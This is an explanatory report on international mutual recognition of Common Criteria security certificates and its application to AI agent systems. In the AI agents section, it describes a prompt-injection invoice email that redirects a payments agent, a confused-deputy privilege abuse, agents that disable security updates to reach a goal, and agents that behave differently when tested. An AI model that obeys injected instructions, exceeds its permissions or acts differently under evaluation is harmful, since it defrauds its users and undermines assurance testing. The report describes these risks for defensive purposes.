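# International mutual recognition of security assurance for AI agent systems

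## Security certificates, mutual recognition and AI agents

Mutual recognition is an agreement by which each party accepts the other's test results, certificates or testing bodies without repeating the work. Governments have used it since the 1990s for the security of information technology (IT) products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. Their main agreement is the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), under which more than thirty countries accept one another's certificates within a set scope. The certificates are based on the Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for evaluating the security of IT products. A certificate provides security assurance, which means grounds for confidence, based on testing and review, that a system has the security properties claimed for it. Companies now sell AI agents that read private data and spend money,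 and their foreign customers need the same kind of assurance.

Suppose a Dutch ministry wants to buy a firewall made in California, and the seller offers an American certificate. The ministry cannot practically audit the inside of the device. Its own evaluation would usually take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a study of how Common Criteria evaluations go wrong. The certificate lets the ministry skip that evaluation, but whether it can skip any other checks depends on what the American evaluators did.

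### One firewall, from claim to certificate

In 2024 Palo Alto Networks had a family of firewalls running version 11.1.4 of its PAN-OS software evaluated in the United States. A firewall controls which traffic can pass between the internet and an office network, for example. The *Validation Report for Palo Alto Networks PA-400 Series* (2024) describes the steps. It comes from the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), the American certification body, which reviews a laboratory's evaluation and issues the certificate.

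The maker starts by writing a security target, which states its claims for the product and therefore what the evaluators will check. The security target also defines the target of evaluation, the part of the product, in a named version and configuration, that the evaluators examine. Palo Alto Networks claimed conformance to a protection profile, a shared set of security requirements for one category of product, in this case network devices, with add-on modules for firewalls, virtual private network gateways and intrusion prevention. The base profile is a collaborative protection profile, written by an international group endorsed under the CCRA. The evaluation does not cover capabilities beyond these documents. Palo Alto Networks' *PAN OS 11.2 Security Target* (2024), the same document adapted to a later release, excludes Layer 2 switching and transparent in-line deployment, although the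 firewalls support both.

The maker also chooses and pays the laboratory. Leidos, a commercial laboratory in Columbia, Maryland, tested the firewalls from March to July 2024. Its evaluators received the product as a customer would, installed it by following the maker's guidance, and ran the tests prescribed for the profile and its modules. Patel, who used to do this work at an accredited American laboratory, describes such tests. In one, an evaluator offers the device one encryption method at a time and compares what it accepts with what the security target lists. In another, the evaluator presents a deliberately broken digital credential and checks whether the device refuses it for the right reason. The certificate covers all 35 physical models of the firewall, of which Leidos tested three, along with virtual versions under three host systems.

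The evaluators recorded a pass, a fail or an inconclusive result for each unit of work, and raised anything other than a pass with the maker. They also searched public databases for known vulnerabilities, most recently on 17 September 2024. They concluded that no remaining flaw could be exploited by an attacker with "basic attack potential", roughly someone with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge.

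NIAP's reviewers, from the Aerospace Corporation and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory, monitored the work throughout and agreed with the results. NIAP issued its report on 19 September 2024. Outsiders can read that report, the security target and a description of the tests, but Leidos keeps the full technical report. A buyer in The Hague therefore sees the conclusions but only part of the evidence.

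### What the certificate covers

The certificate shows only that an accredited laboratory examined this version, in this configuration, against these requirements, and that a national body reviewed the work. NIAP expressly disclaims any endorsement or warranty. The evaluation assumed that the owner keeps the device in a physically protected place, that its administrators are trustworthy and that somebody installs updates. The evaluators searched only for "obvious" vulnerabilities, which the methodology defines as easy to exploit with minimal understanding, skill and resources.

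A certified product can therefore contain a serious flaw, as this one did. On 18 November 2024, sixty days after the report, the US government added a vulnerability in PAN-OS to its catalogue of flaws under active exploitation, according to the vulnerability database of NIST, the US standards institute. The maker's notice, Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2024-0012 PAN-OS* (2024), explains that anyone able to reach the firewall's management web page could become an administrator without logging in. Version 11.1.4 was vulnerable until the customer installed a fix. The flaw was in administrator login, one of the functions evaluated. The laboratory could not have found it by searching public databases, because nobody had yet published it.

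Updates raise a further difficulty, because customers can patch a known vulnerability only by leaving the certified version. Patel treats this as a basic defect of certifying a fixed version. NIAP, which operates the American evaluation scheme CCEVS, eases the problem by encouraging customers to install the maker's patches and, until a set maintenance date, still regarding the patched product as being in its evaluated configuration. In July 2026 the scheme went further and extended the certificate to version 11.2.10-h9. CCEVS's *Assurance Continuity Maintenance Report for Palo Alto Networks PA-400 Series* (2026) lists 44 new features and 1,602 corrections, including the repair of the login flaw, and classes all of them as minor. The scheme relied on the maker's own analysis and repeat tests, together with a new search of vulnerability databases, which is much less than a second evaluation.

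So the Dutch ministry doesn't have to repeat the work Leidos did. It still has to check that the features it plans to use fall inside the security target, set up the firewall exactly as the guidance prescribes, and keep patching it.

### Depth of examination and competence of the examiner

Two certificates under the same standard can reflect very different amounts of work. The traditional measure of that work is the evaluation assurance level (EAL), a grade from 1 to 7 for how deeply the evaluators examined a product. Each level includes the requirements of the one below and adds more. India's certification scheme warns in its *FAQ* that a higher level does not necessarily mean better security, only more extensive verification of the maker's claims.

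| Level | Official name | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Independent tests of the security functions against a basic specification |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | An outline of the design and the developer's own test evidence |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage and controls on the place of development |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Detailed design documents and access to source code |
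| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | Design descriptions in a structured notation; tests against more capable attackers |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | A formal model of the security policy; tests against highly capable attackers |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | A mathematical specification of the design and complete independent testing |

The United States has given up these grades. Under its rule of exact conformance, every product in a category must meet the same protection profile, with no requirements added or omitted. This makes two firewalls easy to compare. The assurance requirements that NIAP lists for the Palo Alto firewalls are those of EAL1 plus one on the handling of reported flaws, although the profile specifies the laboratory's tests in far more detail than EAL1 alone would.

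A foreign buyer also needs some reason to trust the laboratory. Accreditation provides one by formally confirming that a laboratory or certification body is competent and impartial. It covers the organisation, not the products it evaluates. In the United States, the government's National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program accredits the Common Criteria laboratories. Trade agreements use the broader term "conformity assessment body" for any organisation that tests, inspects or certifies products against requirements.

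### What one state can recognise in another

A state that wants to avoid duplicate work can accept several different things from abroad, and they demand different amounts of trust.

It can accept *test results*. The Dutch authorities would review Leidos's records against their own criteria and issue their own certificate. They would avoid months of laboratory testing but still make the final judgement.

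It can accept *certificates*. The Dutch authorities then adopt NIAP's decision as well, and the product needs no second certificate. The CCRA works this way. A member relies on both the foreign laboratory and the foreign body that supervised it, which is why members care so much about how the others run their schemes.

The importing state can accept *testing bodies*, agreeing that a particular laboratory abroad is competent to test products against the importing state's own requirements. It still decides what products are tested for, but gives up control over who tests them. For example, an American laboratory could test a firewall under European rules, and European authorities would accept the result.

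Finally, it can accept another state's *whole regime* and treat a product that satisfies the foreign rules as satisfying its own. Nobody then checks the product against the importer's requirements. This requires the most trust, because later changes to the foreign rules, or lax enforcement of them, directly affect the importer's market.

Recognising foreign evaluations is different from adopting common rules. A government can write the Common Criteria into its purchasing policy and still insist that a domestic laboratory do the evaluation. States with quite different requirements also sometimes recognise each other's laboratories, which learn to test for the other state's market. Common rules make recognition easier because an importer can see what a foreign certificate means, but they do not guarantee common methods. Patel points out that American exact conformance and the graded evaluations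 still usual in much of the world have diverged, although both use the same standard, and considers it an open question whether recognition will narrow as a result.

### AI agent systems

An AI agent system is an AI model together with the software, tools, data and permissions that let it carry out tasks. For example, a manufacturer might buy an agent from a foreign vendor for its accounts department. The agent reads the company's email, queries its database and makes payments. When an invoice arrives by email, the software passes the text to a large language model along with the company's standing instructions. The model outputs a request to look up the supplier, and the software runs the query and returns the result. The model then outputs a payment request, which the software carries out through a connection to the bank. Because the model produces only text, and the software and permissions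 around it turn that text into a payment, the agent's security depends on the whole system.

An AI agent's most distinctive weakness is prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material the agent reads, such as emails or web pages, so that it follows the attacker instead of its user. The attack works because a company's instructions and the contents of an email reach the model as text in the same input, and the model cannot reliably tell which words carry authority. A thief with no password could email the accounts department an invoice stating that the supplier's bank details have changed and that the agent should update the database and pay the balance today. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote together, gives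 a similar example in which hidden prompts in phishing emails lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

Excessive permissions make any successful attack worse. The same guidance describes a procurement agent, similar to the payments agent, with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent, gains the agent's privileges, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action took place under a trusted identity. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few rights manipulates a program that has many. An attacker who steals the agent's digital keys can get a similar result by impersonating it.

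Agents can also cause harm without an attacker. An agent may reach its goal in a way its owner did not want. The agencies give the example of an agent that disables security updates to keep a server running. When several agents work together, one may make up a fact that another then uses as input. An agent may also behave differently when tested, which undermines the testing that assurance depends on.

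The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that pays invoices is hard to fit within that advice, and a company that buys one anyway has good reason to want evidence beyond the vendor's claims. The guidance gives five countries a common description of the dangers but does not commit any of them to accept another's test of an agent.

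### Who gains from recognition

Without mutual recognition, the vendor of the payments agent needs a separate evaluation in every country that demands one. The delay may matter more than the fees. If the vendor changes its model every few months, the second country's evaluators could still be studying a version it no longer sells. Where governments buy only certified products, a vendor without a local certificate cannot sell to them at all.

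The buyer can choose from more agents and gets evidence it could not have produced itself. But it has to rely on a laboratory that the vendor chose and paid, and that a foreign authority supervises. If the agent sends money to a thief, the buyer initially bears the loss.

By accepting foreign certificates, the buyer's government can save its scarce evaluators' time, but it gives up the chance to examine the product itself. That loss matters when the certifier has other interests. The American scheme is run jointly by the national standards institute and the National Security Agency, so a government that accepts its certificates also accepts an intelligence service's role in the scheme. The vendor's government wants its companies to sell abroad, so it needs foreign authorities to keep trusting its certificates, including those its laboratories issue to products that later fail.

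## How the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement works

Governments began evaluating the security of commercial computers in the early 1980s, each for its own purchases. They began recognizing each other's evaluations about fifteen years later. By then, manufacturers faced different criteria from several governments.

### From the Orange Book to a shared standard

The US Department of Defense issued its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book after the colour of the cover, in 1983. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, connects the criteria with the US government's shift from paying for research and the development of secure systems to evaluating commercial products. Evaluators completed the first evaluation in 1984, according to Cryptosmith's *Computer Security Product Evaluations*.

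Under the Orange Book, evaluators assigned each system to a class. The most commercially important class was C2, which required a system to identify its users, control who could read which files, and keep a log. At first a US government centre did all the evaluations, and its small staff could finish only a few a year.

France, Germany, Britain and the Netherlands then agreed on their own criteria, the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC), which the European Commission announced in September 1990. Under ITSEC, a manufacturer could choose among commercial laboratories, as Palo Alto Networks later did when it hired Leidos. Canada wrote a third set of criteria.

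A company selling worldwide now had to decide which criteria to build for, and it could not be sure that customers elsewhere would accept the result. *Secure Information Processing versus the Concept of Product Evaluation* (1993), from the European computer manufacturers' association ECMA, described the problem and put the cost of an evaluation at 10 to 40 per cent of a product's development cost, or millions of dollars each time. By the end of an American evaluation, the manufacturer was usually shipping a later version than the one evaluated. Developers also complained of "criteria creep", because a mechanism that had passed in one evaluation could fail in a later one.

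ECMA represented manufacturers, who wanted to do more of the checking themselves, and it repeated reported cost figures without giving their source. But whatever the exact cost, a manufacturer could have to pay for two evaluations, because an American rating did not automatically count under ITSEC, nor an ITSEC rating under the American scheme.

The governments responded by merging their criteria. NIST's *Common Criteria* (1998) describes a five-year project in which NIST and the National Security Agency (NSA) worked with security organisations from Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. They wanted to replace the North American and European criteria with one standard that could be used worldwide. With a single standard, manufacturers knew what to build, but a German buyer still had no particular reason to trust a Canadian laboratory. The governments needed a second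 agreement to establish that trust.

Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States signed a Common Criteria recognition arrangement on 5 October 1998. The Netherlands had helped write the criteria but abstained for the time being because its evaluation programme was not yet in place, according to Troy in *Common Criteria News*. Route Fifty's *U.S., four nations agree on security evaluation criteria* (1998) predicted that the 44-page agreement would eventually replace both the Orange Book and FIPS 140-1, the American standard for cryptographic modules. The Orange Book did disappear, but FIPS 140 survives in a later version, so a product with a Common Criteria certificate may still need a separate test of its encryption before American agencies can use it.

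European governments had a recognition agreement of their own, SOG-IS (1999), named after a group of senior officials for information security. Its members recognised a certificate if the evaluators and certifiers had applied agreed, public criteria "in a duly professional manner". The Common Criteria arrangement uses the same phrase.

Australia and New Zealand joined the five founders, and on 23 May 2000 Finland, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain signed in Baltimore. NSA's *Membership in International Computer Security Arrangement Increases to Thirteen Nations* (2000) presented the expansion as enlarging the international market for evaluated products. The text they signed, Common Criteria (2000), set out most of the mechanisms that members still use. Members replaced it in 2014 with the version now in force, which narrowed the range of certificates they must accept and tightened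 the rules on who may issue them.

### Who issues certificates and who only accepts them

Only government organisations can be members, in one of two roles. A certificate-authorising member sponsors a certification body in its own country and backs that body's certificates with its authority. A certificate-consuming member issues no certificates but plans to accept those of other members. Every member has a seat on the Management Committee, which runs the arrangement.

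Ukraine became a consuming member in 2025. According to its communications security service, the country can now accept foreign certificates without testing or certifying the products again, and expects to save money (Interfax-Ukraine, 2025). Other members do not recognise certificates issued in Ukraine, so a Ukrainian software company that wants a certificate they will accept must still apply to a certification body in an authorising country.

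The rules on certification bodies have become stricter over time. In 2000 the members agreed that governmental and non-governmental bodies could both do trustworthy work, and provided for both. A 2006 Management Committee procedure covers countries that want several bodies or a commercial one. The 2014 text allows one governmental body per country and excludes purely commercial ones. Members interpret "governmental" fairly broadly, and the authorising bodies listed in Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* include a Polish national research institute and the Turkish Standards Institution.

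The restriction probably exists because a private certification body depends on fees from the companies whose products it judges. Vendors already pay the laboratories that evaluate their products, as Palo Alto Networks did with Leidos. If the certification body had the same incentive as the laboratory, a foreign government would have much less reason to accept the certificate. A single governmental body also gives the other members one organization to question when something goes wrong.

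European Union law has replaced member states' national Common Criteria schemes with a single EU scheme, the EUCC. Member states have been able to issue EUCC certificates since 27 February 2025, according to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2025). The national schemes could no longer issue new certificates from the start of March 2026, according to atsec's *One Year of EUCC* (2026). Seven of the eighteen authorising members of the CCRA are EU states.

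Under the EUCC, a private company can be the certification body. The testing company atsec runs one, which has approved two laboratories in the same group. atsec also plans to keep working with Sweden's governmental body under an arrangement for "CCRA and EUCC Co-existence". So a public authority still seems to answer to the other CCRA members, although a private firm may do more of the certifying.

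### Admission and inspection

A country that wants to issue certificates first needs a laboratory, which an accreditation body assesses against an international standard for testing laboratories. The national certification body then assesses whether the laboratory's staff can evaluate IT security, and licenses the laboratory if they can. The Common Criteria text of 2000 also allows a laboratory to operate under a national law or official procedure instead of accreditation, provided it meets the arrangement's own requirements.

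The certification body must be accredited or have a similar legal basis. It must monitor all evaluations in progress in its country and make sure the laboratories work impartially, apply the criteria correctly and protect confidential information. NIAP's reviewers did this in the American firewall evaluation.

Existing members then carry out a shadow certification, in which their experts follow the candidate body as it supervises a real evaluation and judge whether it meets the standard members expect of one another. This gives them better evidence than paperwork would, because they can see how the candidate's staff respond when, for example, a laboratory's argument is weak or a manufacturer disputes a result.

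All existing members must agree before a new country can join, and must agree again before its certification body can issue recognised certificates. Under a Management Committee rule, a consuming member must also wait for a set period before it can become an authorising one. Poland joined as a consuming member in December 2018 and became an authorising one in February 2023.

After a certification body is admitted, other members assess it at least every five years to check that it still works as the arrangement requires. With eighteen bodies, that means three or four assessments in an average year. Under the 2000 text, each member bears its own costs, so the authorising countries pay for inspecting each other as well as for running their schemes. Members should also promptly warn one another of any planned domestic change that might affect their ability to meet the conditions.

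The inspectors examine how a certification body supervises its laboratories. They don't retest the products it has certified, because retesting them would defeat the purpose of recognition. An assessment can therefore reveal careless supervision, but it won't normally detect a serious flaw in a particular firewall.

### Why governments trust the results

The members admitted in 2000 that even the most carefully written criteria could not cover every case, and that evaluators would often have to use expert judgement. NIAP, for example, accepted tests on three firewall models as enough to certify all 35. A Dutch official cannot tell from the standard alone whether that was reasonable. The official has to rely on NIAP's judgement, and the Dutch authorities know NIAP through years of meetings, shared interpretations and inspections.

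The signatories in 2000 included the signals intelligence agencies of the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and the information security arm of their British counterpart. These agencies had already been exchanging far more sensitive material for decades.

Several current members belong to their countries' security services. NIAP has its office at Fort Meade, where the NSA is based. The Canadian scheme belongs to the Communications Security Establishment, the country's signals intelligence agency, and the Spanish one to the National Intelligence Centre. Greece's National Intelligence Service represents it as a consuming member. Other members are civilian, including India's electronics ministry, a Japanese agency that promotes information technology, and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure.

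Intelligence agencies bring expertise because they study how attackers break into systems. They also break into foreign systems themselves, so an undisclosed flaw in a widely used firewall is valuable to them. Another member cannot be certain that such an agency reports every weakness it knows about, and inspecting the agency's certification procedures would be unlikely to show whether it does.

This trust has little legal backing. Under Article 18, the arrangement has no binding effect in national or international law, although Onmanorama's *India assumes chair of Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB)* (2026) calls it an international treaty. The members also undertake not to enforce it in any court. It gives outsiders no rights, so a manufacturer cannot sue under it if a foreign government refuses its certificate. In the 2000 text, the members only "plan to" recognise certificates, and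 the inspections are titled "Voluntary Periodic Assessments".

A member also does not vouch for a product when it recognises the product's certificate. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which runs the Canadian scheme, recommends buying certified products but makes the same disclaimer as NIAP. Its disclaimer also covers every organisation that recognises the Centre's certificates. If a certified firewall fails, the Dutch ministry has no claim under the arrangement against the American authorities.

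The main sanction is loss of recognition. Members who cannot settle a disagreement may stop accepting the certificates concerned. This is a serious threat to an authorising country because its certificates would lose much of their value to exporters, who could take their business to another member's scheme.

Because decisions must be unanimous, no member has to trust a newcomer it doubts. However, any one of the 36 members can also block a change to the text. The members have avoided some of this difficulty by settling practical questions through committee resolutions and procedures, which don't change the main text.

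### Growing membership, but no more issuers

The arrangement had 26 members in the early 2010s, 16 of which issued certificates. India became an authorising member in September 2013. Common Criteria's *News and Events*, the members' official notices, records the later changes. The table tracks the members that issue certificates and those that do not since January 2019, based on the totals in those notices and each change of status.

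| Date | Change | Authorising members | Consuming members |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| January 2019 | Singapore starts authorising; Indonesia joins | 18 | 12 |
| September 2019 | Slovakia joins | 18 | 13 |
| October 2019 | United Kingdom stops issuing | 17 | 14 |
| October 2021 | New Zealand gives up authorising status | 16 | 15 |
| February–March 2023 | Poland and Qatar start authorising | 18 | 13 |
| December 2024 | Belgium and Jordan join | 18 | 15 |
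| June–August 2025 | Ukraine, Bangladesh and Cyprus join | 18 | 18 |

Cyprus became the 36th member in August 2025, and the official list still showed 36 members in September 2026. Neither China nor Russia was among them. The programme for that month's International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC) in Rome included a *Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) New Member Signing Ceremony (P10e)* on 29 September, but did not name any country. A signing ceremony does not necessarily raise the total, since Ukraine's took place in Incheon, South Korea, after the members had announced its accession.

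The arrangement has as many authorising members as it had in January 2019, but 50% more consuming members. Two of the countries that moved into the consuming group had been issuing certificates since the early years.

The United Kingdom, one of the five founders, announced in October 2019 that it had stopped running a national certification scheme. Its National Cyber Security Centre argued that good security depends on how companies develop products, how customers design their systems, and how quickly both respond to threats. The centre saw some value in evaluating individual products but thought this was becoming less relevant. It also cited limited demand from British buyers and developers, and concluded that the scheme was no longer an appropriate use of its resources. Britain still recognises other members' certificates and helps to write shared protection profiles.

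Weak demand for British certificates may mean that the market found evaluation less useful, as the centre believed. But recognition would reduce demand for a British certification body even if certificates were as useful as ever, because a British company can have its product certified in Sweden and use the certificate at home.

New Zealand left the issuing group in 2021. It had run a joint certification authority with Australia, which did most of the work, and it gave up its authorising status so that its formal role would match its actual effort. The joint programme became an Australian one.

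Both countries still benefit from foreign certificates but no longer pay to produce their own. This is a sensible division of labour as long as enough competent bodies remain. But a country that closes its scheme gradually loses people who can judge whether another country's evaluators did their job well. If many of the larger members followed Britain, the rest would have fewer qualified inspectors and more certificates to supervise.

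### The five-year limit on certificates

For years, a Common Criteria certificate had no expiry date and remained valid until the issuer withdrew it, even if attackers had since learned new methods. *Certificate validity*, published by the European group SOG-IS, explains that a buyer or regulator looking at an old certificate had no way to judge whether the product was still suitable, especially for continuous use.

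In July 2017 the Common Criteria Development Board, the committee responsible for the standard, limited the validity of mutually recognised certificates. Certificates now stay on the main list of certified products for five years, and since 1 June 2019 the members have moved expired ones to a separate archive. The board also published a draft procedure for extending a certificate's validity.

Individual schemes can use a shorter validity period. The sec-certs database *Common Criteria* lists an American certificate for Juniper network switches dated 1 June 2026, with an archive date two years later. A French certificate for identity-card software issued the same day runs until June 2031.

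A buyer can tell from an expiry date that the evidence is getting old, but not whether the product was secure during the five years. Five years may suit a smart card that hardly changes after it leaves the factory, but the vendor of the payments agent could replace its AI model many times in that period.

### How many evaluations recognition has saved

Certification has grown greatly since governments adopted the common standard. Cryptosmith, whose author has repeatedly tracked down evaluation reports from around the world, reports that the number of evaluations has "skyrocketed". By September 2026 the sec-certs database held 6,995 Common Criteria records, about 250 for each year since the first recognition agreement.

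That figure includes inactive certificates and counts certificates rather than products. The French company IN Smart Identity, for instance, holds separate certificates for different configurations of the same version of its identity-card software. Some of the growth would probably have happened without recognition, because governments were buying more computers and requiring certificates for them. The total shows how widely people use the standard, but not how many second evaluations the arrangement prevented.

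The members' published figures include no official count of products evaluated under one member's scheme and accepted by another, but one testing company's records give a partial count. By March 2026, atsec had completed more than 238 evaluations under the German, Swedish and Italian schemes over about 25 years. NIAP had used those European evaluations to add 52 of the products to its own list for American government buyers.

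If each of those manufacturers would otherwise have paid for an American evaluation, they saved more than $10 million in total. This assumes 52 evaluations at $200,000 each, which is towards the low end of Patel's estimate. The real figure could be lower, because some manufacturers might have stayed out of the American market instead. But it covers only one company's customers and one importing country, so the total across all members must be considerably larger.

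In the same figures, the share of atsec's completed evaluations that led to an American listing varied widely by country. It was 15 of about 23 under the Italian scheme, 33 of about 91 under the Swedish and 4 of about 122 under the German. Some of the German customers may never have wanted to sell to the American government, and atsec gives no breakdown by type of product. Still, most of these European evaluations did not lead to an American listing, although the United States and all three European countries belonged to the same arrangement.

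## The dispute over which certificates to recognise

CCRA members promise to recognise only part of each other's evaluation work, which may help explain why so few of atsec's European evaluations led to an American listing. Article 2 of the arrangement sets the limit, and in 2014 the members lowered it for most products. The American scheme wanted every product in a category to pass the same tests, so that buyers could compare the results. Europe had a large smart-card industry, which depended on skilled evaluators attacking its products in depth.

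### From EAL4 to EAL2

Each evaluation assurance level (EAL) in the Common Criteria is made up of separate requirements, called assurance components, such as those for design documents, testing and the search for vulnerabilities. Under the Common Criteria text of 2000, members recognised certificates based on any of the components in EAL1 to EAL4, regardless of the kind of product or who had written its security requirements. The founders also left room to add higher levels later.

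In 2014 the members narrowed recognition instead. They still recognise components up to EAL4 if the product meets a collaborative protection profile. An international technical community of vendors, laboratories and governments, endorsed by the Management Committee, develops each profile. For all other products, members recognise only EAL1 and EAL2. Both routes also cover flaw remediation, the maker's procedures for dealing with reported security flaws.

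In February 2025, for example, Sweden's certification body certified cOS Core version 15, firewall software from the Swedish company Clavister, at EAL4+. The plus sign marks an added requirement, here flaw remediation. Under the 2000 text, Canada would have recognised the result in full. According to the members' official list, CCRA's *Certified Products*, members should now treat a certificate at EAL3 or above as EAL2 unless it claims a collaborative profile, and Clavister's entry shows no such claim. Under the arrangement, Canada therefore need only recognise the checking that EAL2 requires, which does not include the source code that evaluators see at EAL4. Canadian officials can still read the Swedish report and give the deeper work full credit.

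The change took effect in stages over 36 months. BSI, Germany's certification body, explains the rules in *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*.

| Position of an EAL4 product without a collaborative profile | Recognised under the CCRA as |
|---|---|
| Certified before 8 September 2014 | EAL4 |
| Evaluation already under way on 8 September 2014 | EAL4 |
| Old certificate updated or renewed by 8 September 2017 | EAL4 |
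| Old certificate updated or renewed after 8 September 2017 | EAL2 |
| Evaluation begun after 8 September 2014 | EAL2 |

France certified a smart card from Oberthur Technologies at EAL4+ in February 2014. The record in sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* lists the certificate as recognised under both the CCRA and SOG-IS, the European agreement. If Oberthur had applied for its certificate eight months later, only SOG-IS would have covered the full EAL4.

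### Two years of negotiation

The reform began with a vision statement that the Management Committee adopted in Paris on 17 September 2012. Governments had become more interested in writing protection profiles with vendors and laboratories, and in using the same profile for purchasing in several countries. According to the CCRA (2012), every member supported collaborative profiles, but two disagreed with limiting all other recognition to EAL2. The committee did not name the two and planned workshops to persuade them. They must have eventually accepted the limit, because any change to the text needs unanimous consent, and all 26 governments ratified the new limit in September 2014.

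The committee's chair, Dag Ströman, came from the Swedish government and strongly supported the reform, so the split was not simply between America and Europe. In Common Criteria's official notices, Ströman argued that without it, vendors might have to certify a product several times against "similar but disparate national requirements". The members also hoped to raise the general level of security without making certified products more expensive or slower to reach the market.

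### The American case for a common test list

NIAP stopped accepting evaluations based on assurance levels in 2013, according to *NIAP Certification vs EAL Certification for Security Testing*, a guide from the equipment vendor Black Box. Under the old system, each maker could largely decide what to claim in its security target, so two firewalls could both hold EAL4 certificates even though the evaluators had checked different functions.

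Exact conformance removes this problem. It forbids even extra claims, because each would require a test that rival products had not faced. The standard template for American profiles, Common Criteria's *Protection Profile for QQQQ*, includes this requirement. In July 2017 the CCRA's development board began an international trial of exact conformance for evaluations under collaborative profiles, and later extended the trial to the end of 2018.

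A common profile also needs common tests. For routers, switches and similar equipment, the international technical community ND iTC publishes a mandatory document that sets out what evaluators must test and how thoroughly. A laboratory in Japan should then reach the same result as one in Maryland. Developers can read the tests in advance and prepare for them.

NIAP (2023) says the scheme gives American agencies clearer purchasing decisions and faster access to commercial products, and spares each agency from repeating the testing. Faster access improves security when a slower process would certify software that the maker has already replaced. The scheme also has commercial aims. NIAP's briefing slides describe its work in the CCRA as a way to remove trade barriers and put the United States in a leading position. A single international test list suits American technology companies because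 they sell the same products in many countries.

A fixed list covers only what its writers thought to include. NIAP tightened its policy in February 2025 and, according to atsec, a profile must now cover a product's "core functionality", defined as the main purpose for which the maker markets it. Without such a rule, a maker could get a product certified under a profile that covered, say, its encrypted connections but not the job customers bought it to do.

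### The European case for expert attack

Eurosmart's *The new paradigm of security certification* (2020) argues for high assurance levels on behalf of the European smart-card industry. Passports, identity cards and residence permits contain chips, and a forger who defeats the chip may be able to cross a border under a false identity. European and national laws therefore require EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5, the highest of five levels of vulnerability analysis. At this level, evaluators consider attackers with high skill, expensive equipment and plenty of time.

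These attackers have physical access to the product, so they can measure a chip's power use while it encrypts, disturb it with a laser, or grind off its casing. No fixed list of tests covers such attacks for long, because researchers keep developing new ones, and a technique that fails on one chip may work on another after some adjustment, so a good evaluator has to improvise. Eurosmart overstates the value of AVA_VAN.5 when it says that passing demonstrates that nobody can tamper with the embedded software. A pass shows only that capable people tried and failed, and researchers have broken chips after they received high-level certificates.

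The smart card industry had a lot to lose from an EAL2 limit. *CC for Smart Cards and Mobile Security* (Slegers, 2017) reports that smart cards accounted for 52% of all Common Criteria certificates since 1999 and 46% of those from the most recent five years, and that they were heavily concentrated at EAL4+ and above. The 2014 limit therefore ended general recognition of evaluation work above EAL2 for the most common type of certified product.

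Helmut Kurth, an evaluator at atsec, raised a different objection in the company's *One year after the Vision Statement* (2013). He accepted collaborative profiles in principle but thought the underlying standard and methodology were too weak to support them. He argued that the members had never specified what technical competence a laboratory or certification body needed, or how to supervise them closely enough to get comparable results.

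Kurth had just spent 18 months helping to write a profile for operating systems. The participants agreed fairly easily on the functions an operating system should have. They found it "hard to impossible" to agree on how evaluators should check those functions, because the two systems they used as models had different designs, customers and methods of development. They also discussed whether an evaluator of an open-source product could read its source code. One certification scheme, which Kurth did not name, at first said no, because reading the code would "destroy comparability of evaluations".

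That answer follows from the American reasoning, although it sounds absurd. If evaluators may use whatever evidence they like, the better ones find more flaws, and a product's result depends partly on who examined it. This is why a smart-card maker would hire a good laboratory, but it makes the results less useful to a purchasing official comparing two firewalls.

Mutual recognition is easier when laboratories work from a fixed list of tests than when they search freely for weaknesses. A Japanese official needs to trust only that a Canadian laboratory ran the prescribed tests properly, but if the laboratory spent three months trying to break a chip, the official must also trust its skill and imagination. In an inspection every five years, members can check whether a laboratory follows a procedure much more easily than they can judge how skilled it is.

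### Deep recognition among a few European bodies

European governments recognised one another's high-level certificates but narrowed the terms several years before the CCRA did. BSI's *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates* describes three successive agreements. The second, from 1999, covered Common Criteria certificates from Germany, France and the United Kingdom up to EAL7, and the Netherlands was added in January 2009. The third took effect in April 2010 and reduced general recognition to EAL4.

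SOG-IS's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (2010) restricted higher recognition to "technical domains", groups of similar products that need the same specialist skills. The first domain covered smart cards and similar devices. The members later added hardware with security boxes, which is equipment in a case that resists physical tampering.

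A certification body must qualify separately for each domain by giving extra proof of its competence. It must also apply the group's shared documents on attack methods, which evaluators use to judge an attack's difficulty. If a certificate goes beyond what the body has qualified for, the body may display the SOG-IS mark only with a statement of the level and domains that recognition covers.

In April 2010 only the German, French, British and Dutch bodies qualified for the smart-card group. The Spanish body joined them in May 2013. The Swedish body gained recognition up to EAL4 in the same month but did not join the group, so Germany would recognise a Swedish smart-card certificate at EAL5 only up to EAL4.

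SOG-IS kept expert evaluation within a recognition agreement by limiting recognition at higher assurance levels to a few issuers, checking their skills in one type of product, and having them write down what they knew about attacks. The CCRA does not distinguish between issuers in this way, so its EAL2 limit applies equally to Germany and to a country that began issuing certificates last year.

The European agreement also restricted membership to countries in the EU or the European Free Trade Association, which includes Norway and Switzerland. A Japanese certification body could not qualify, however skilled its smart-card evaluators were. According to Eurosmart (2022), EU rules on identity documents usually required at least EAL4+ with AVA_VAN.5, and the SOG-IS agreement governed recognition in Europe. So a foreign chip maker that wanted to supply European passports would in practice have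 needed a certificate from a qualified European body.

### The EU takes over

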